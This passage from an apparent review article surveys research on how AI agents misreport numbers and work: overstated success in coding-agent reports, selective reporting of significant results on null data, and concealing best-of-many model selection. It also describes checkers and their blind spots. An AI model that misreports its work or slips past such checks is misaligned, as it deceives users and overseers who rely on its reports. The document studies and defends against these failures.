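One paper claimed that a measure of entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The program matched this claim to an entry of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the program certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program didn't certify the claim.

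The table compares the checker with a presence check and with Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the claim and the three best-matching entries.

| Method | Traceable claims accepted (of 158) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Presence check | 158 | 50 |
| Checker | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 150 | 19 |

Of the 85 claims the checker certified, 78 were traceable (92%, with a plausible range of 84% to 97%). But after correction for the sampling, it certified only 23% of real claims. Most of the uncertified claims in the sample were also traceable (80 of 126), so an uncertified number needs a closer look, but treating it as false would usually be a mistake.

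The checker may do worse on ordinary tables, where neighbouring rows have nearly the same labels. Suppose a report gives North's average cost per visit in Q2 as $192.69, which is South's figure. If the words around the claim are "North", "Q2", "cost" and "visit", and those attached to the entry are "South", "Q2", "cost" and "visit", the score is 3 / √(5 × 4) = 0.67, far above the threshold. No decoy would match anything in such a small file, so the checker would certify a false claim.

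A certified number can also come from a badly designed experiment, because the checker tests only its provenance.

Across 99 papers, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% in each of the other agents' papers. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 14%, although the LLM judge had given its papers high marks. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper for tracing numbers, so it may have seen mainly the headline figures. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they didn't label enough of Claude Opus 5.5's claims to test it.

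Pass rates also depend on the judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers, it passed 12, whereas the original judge had passed six.

### Coding agents' work reports

Agents also report on their own actions, such as which files they changed and which tests they ran. Someone who asks for a cleaned dataset may have only the agent's word that it checked every row. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines such statements in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents.

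They used two separate samples. To find out what kinds of false or unsupported claims occur, they collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. This gave 339 claims that they could classify:

| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" but had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project |
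| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | It counted 14 open tasks when its records showed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | It blamed one component for missing sound without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | It called a new version healthy on the basis of a check on the old one |

(Some claims belong to more than one category.)

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work and the tests it cited had passed, but those tests didn't establish what the agent claimed in its report.

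Misattribution is much rarer here than in the research papers, but the two shares measure different things. About 80% of the unsupported *numbers* in the papers had a wrong source, whereas the 8.3% is a share of all false claims, most of which contain no number. Only 11 of the 339 claims misreported a quantity. The sample also favours problems that users notice, and they could easily miss a wrong count in a long summary.

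The researchers drew 435 reports at random. One researcher compared each report with the agent's earlier records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57. The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their sessions, so the rate may differ inside companies.

Finally, they tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find these claims when it had both the report and the records. One version, FaithDetector, received instructions based on the categories above. The baseline simply asked the model to find unfaithful claims. The published scores imply these counts for 2,356 claims, 484 of them unfaithful:

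| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Baseline | 289 | 195 | 78 |

FaithDetector did far better than the small critics that look for data referencing errors, though on a different task and with a much stronger model. One of its false alarms came after an agent successfully ran an installation command that normally creates a particular file. It raised the alarm because nobody had confirmed the file was there.

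The errors in these counts were also concentrated in some of the reports. About 21% of the claims were unfaithful, and reports averaged just under six claims. If errors were independent, roughly 73% of reports would contain at least one, about twice the actual share.

### People who can see the query

Showing readers the query behind a number may not be enough to let them check it. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, tested 20 professionals and graduate students who all knew SQL. Ten used a tool based on GPT-4o that turned a question into a query they could see and edit. The other ten wrote their own SQL. Everyone attempted the same 12 questions, with hints about which columns to use.

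| | With the tool | Writing SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Wrong answers | 65 | 43 |
| Wrong answers that looked plausible | 34 | 26 |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

People with the tool took 31% less time per question, so both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour.

The gap in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), since each group had only ten people. Part of the gap comes from one session in which the tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that session, the tool's users were right 50% of the time. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

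The plausible wrong answers matter more for reports. One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query that matched any name containing "Adam", which also counted authors with the surname Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. The query ran without an error, and 39 looks plausible. People who wrote their own SQL also submitted plausible wrong answers, so the problem isn't specific to language models. But all these people could read the query and knew the query language. Someone who reads "39 authors are named Adam" in a finished report has even less information for spotting the mistake.

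### Slips, selection and deliberate misreporting

Readers can't tell from a wrong figure alone how the error arose. The agent may have copied the wrong line, run many analyses and kept the most flattering one, or even reported something it had good reason to think was false. The cause matters because a copying mistake leaves the other figures about as reliable as before, while selective reporting makes every favourable figure suspect.

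Checkers can look at whether the errors favour the agent. Careless copying should make some results look better and others worse. If both were equally likely, the chance that at least nine out of ten errors would be flattering is about 1%. But an agent that rechecks disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones will also leave mostly flattering errors, even if it doesn't intend to mislead. The way people find errors can create the same pattern. Most of the admitted claims in the sample overstate success, but users have little reason to challenge an agent for understating its work.

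The bias can also come from the user. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of customers see different versions of a product. Some users asked it whether any seven-day period showed a significant result, and in some sessions the agent recommended techniques such as dropping unfavourable days.

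An agent can report results selectively while copying every number correctly. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result (p ≤ 0.05) between 54% and 98% of the time. A single analysis chosen in advance would be significant about 5% of the time. With 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one is significant rises to 64%, and an agent could report only that one.

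If an error recurs when the agent is rerun, it probably has a lasting cause, because a random slip should rarely happen twice in the same place. That cause may be innocent. For example, an agent that misreads an ambiguous column header as meaning thousands of dollars may do so every time. An error that doesn't recur may still be deliberate, since an agent may choose to misreport on only some runs.

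Gunsilius and colleagues use reruns to detect selection rather than wrong figures. They replay the agent on random subsets of the data and run its original analysis on each subset. They then calculate

*λ* = (how often the agent picks that analysis when its result looks favourable) / (how often it picks that analysis overall)

If *λ* is 1, the agent's choice to report the analysis doesn't depend on the result. If *λ* is 2, the agent is twice as likely to report it when the result looks good. By Bayes' rule, the reported p-value then has to double, so 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. In simulations, this correction lowered the rate of false findings to nearly 5%.

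On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis. In another test, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. A high *λ* therefore doesn't prove intent. The researchers note that looking at the data before choosing an analysis can be enough to bias the result. Their method requires many runs and doesn't cover a user who changes the instructions after seeing the results.

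Checkers who rerun an agent's analysis and compare only the numbers can miss a slanted conclusion. In an experiment in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two agents to pick the defensible analysis whose result best fitted a hypothesis. Neither agent's estimates changed much over 20 runs, but one agent's stated verdict flipped.

Logs can show that a statement is false and that the correct information was available. In the *Into the Unknown* papers, the judge found a claim of 400 training rounds where the logs showed 320, and a claim of ten repeated runs where there had been nine. These errors could still result from carelessness, for example if the agent described its original plan and overlooked a failed run.

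A report's omission of a problem is more telling if the agent's own notes mention it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe such a case from InnovationEval, a 2026 evaluation by the research group Epoch AI. Agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. Their transcripts show that they knew they were doing this, but they disclosed it only in passing or not at all. Simply comparing the reports with the logs would have found no conflict, because each submitted result was real. Logs can also be incomplete, and an agent may have written some of them itself.

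The developers of these models publish some evidence on honesty, but little of it concerns data. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Fable 5 summarized coding work dishonestly in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. That would be a large improvement, but it doesn't seem to carry over to research papers. Fable 5 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its *Into the Unknown* papers, and the checker certified only 8% of their numbers. Both results could be right if most of its errors in the papers were unintentional, or if the test of coding summaries was easier.

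*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), another account of the same document, describes recurring failures in 886 sessions of Anthropic's internal use. Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A guessed total in a data report would be hard to classify as either a mistake or a lie. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

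### Checks before release

A program can check a report before anyone reads it, while the agent can still correct it. Wu, Li and Huang (2026) built such a step into *Vibe-Trading*, a system in which AI agents research and test trading strategies. The agent attaches a hidden declaration to each number in its draft, naming the tool call, field or run that the number came from. The program then applies these rules:

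- Only results from approved tools and from the system's own calculation engine count as evidence. Files that the model wrote or edited don't, because otherwise the agent could write a number into a file and cite the file as proof.
- The number must match the source that the agent declared. The same value in another run doesn't count.
- A derived figure, such as a difference, must follow from its stated formula, and each input needs its own evidence.

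If a number fails the check, the agent can correct the reference, look for evidence or revise the draft. Once the agent runs out of attempts, the program either removes the unsupported numbers where it can do so safely or replaces the whole answer with a fallback message.

Wu and colleagues tested the rules on 24 prepared claims about two simulated strategies. The program accepted all eight valid claims and rejected the eight that used a number from the other strategy and the eight that were invented. When the researchers removed the link between numbers and runs, the program accepted all eight claims with numbers from the other strategy. The test shows that the rules work as designed, but not how often they would catch the errors that agents really make.

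The researchers also ran four complete tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agent saved the correct numbers every time, but only one answer went out in full. The program removed figures it classed as unsupported from two answers, and in the fourth task the agent declined to confirm results that it had saved correctly. A strict check can therefore withhold correct information as well as errors.

The program also let a unit error through. Two tasks involved theta, which measures how fast an option loses value as time passes. The tool gave the loss per day, but both saved reports described it as the loss per year. By the standard formula, the call option in the test loses about $6.41 a year at its starting rate, or less than 2 cents a day, so a reader would think it was losing value hundreds of times more slowly than it was. The program doesn't check every unit, and it doesn't automatically check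 saved report files.

Applied to the clinic table, each kind of check leaves a different gap:

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sources | "South had 275 visits in Q2", with South's Q2 record as the source | "South's visits fell to 301 in Q2", with the same source |
| Excluding the agent's own files | A made-up total that the agent wrote into its notes | A made-up total that the agent's code prints to a log, if the system accepts that log as evidence |
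| Recomputation | "The clinics had 1,286 visits in total" | "The clinics had 1,085 visits in total", if the program also leaves out South's Q2 row |
| Human review | A conclusion that the figures don't support | A plausible figure whose source the reviewer doesn't open |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that having a program insert the numbers would have prevented most of the misattribution in their sample, though the agent would still have had to name the right field.

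Recomputing a result is most useful when it starts from the question, because rerunning the agent's code would repeat any wrong filter. A second model that writes its own query gives more independent evidence, but it may interpret an ambiguous question in the same way. In the SQL study, four people made the same mistake about authors named Adam.

A person has to check whatever the programs can't settle. The 99 research papers contained an average of 147 numbers that the checker could examine, so at 23% coverage a reviewer would still have to trace about 113 per paper. A language model can help sort them. Of the uncertified claims that Claude Opus 5.5 considered traceable, 80% were traceable, so it could put the doubtful ones first. A reviewer could sensibly start with the figures that a decision depends on.

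Human reviewers can also miss that an agent has selected among possible analyses, because each analysis may be reasonable on its own. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different assigned personas drew different conclusions from the same data, and neither human nor AI reviewers found major errors in their methods. To notice the selection, a reviewer would have to know which other analyses the agent had tried or could have tried.

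The A/B testing agent's developers now audit completed sessions for this reason. The audit looks for requests or proposals to search through measures or time periods for a significant result, to exclude data after seeing the outcome, or to extend a test already running. It can flag a report in which every number is correct, but only if the search took place in a recorded session.
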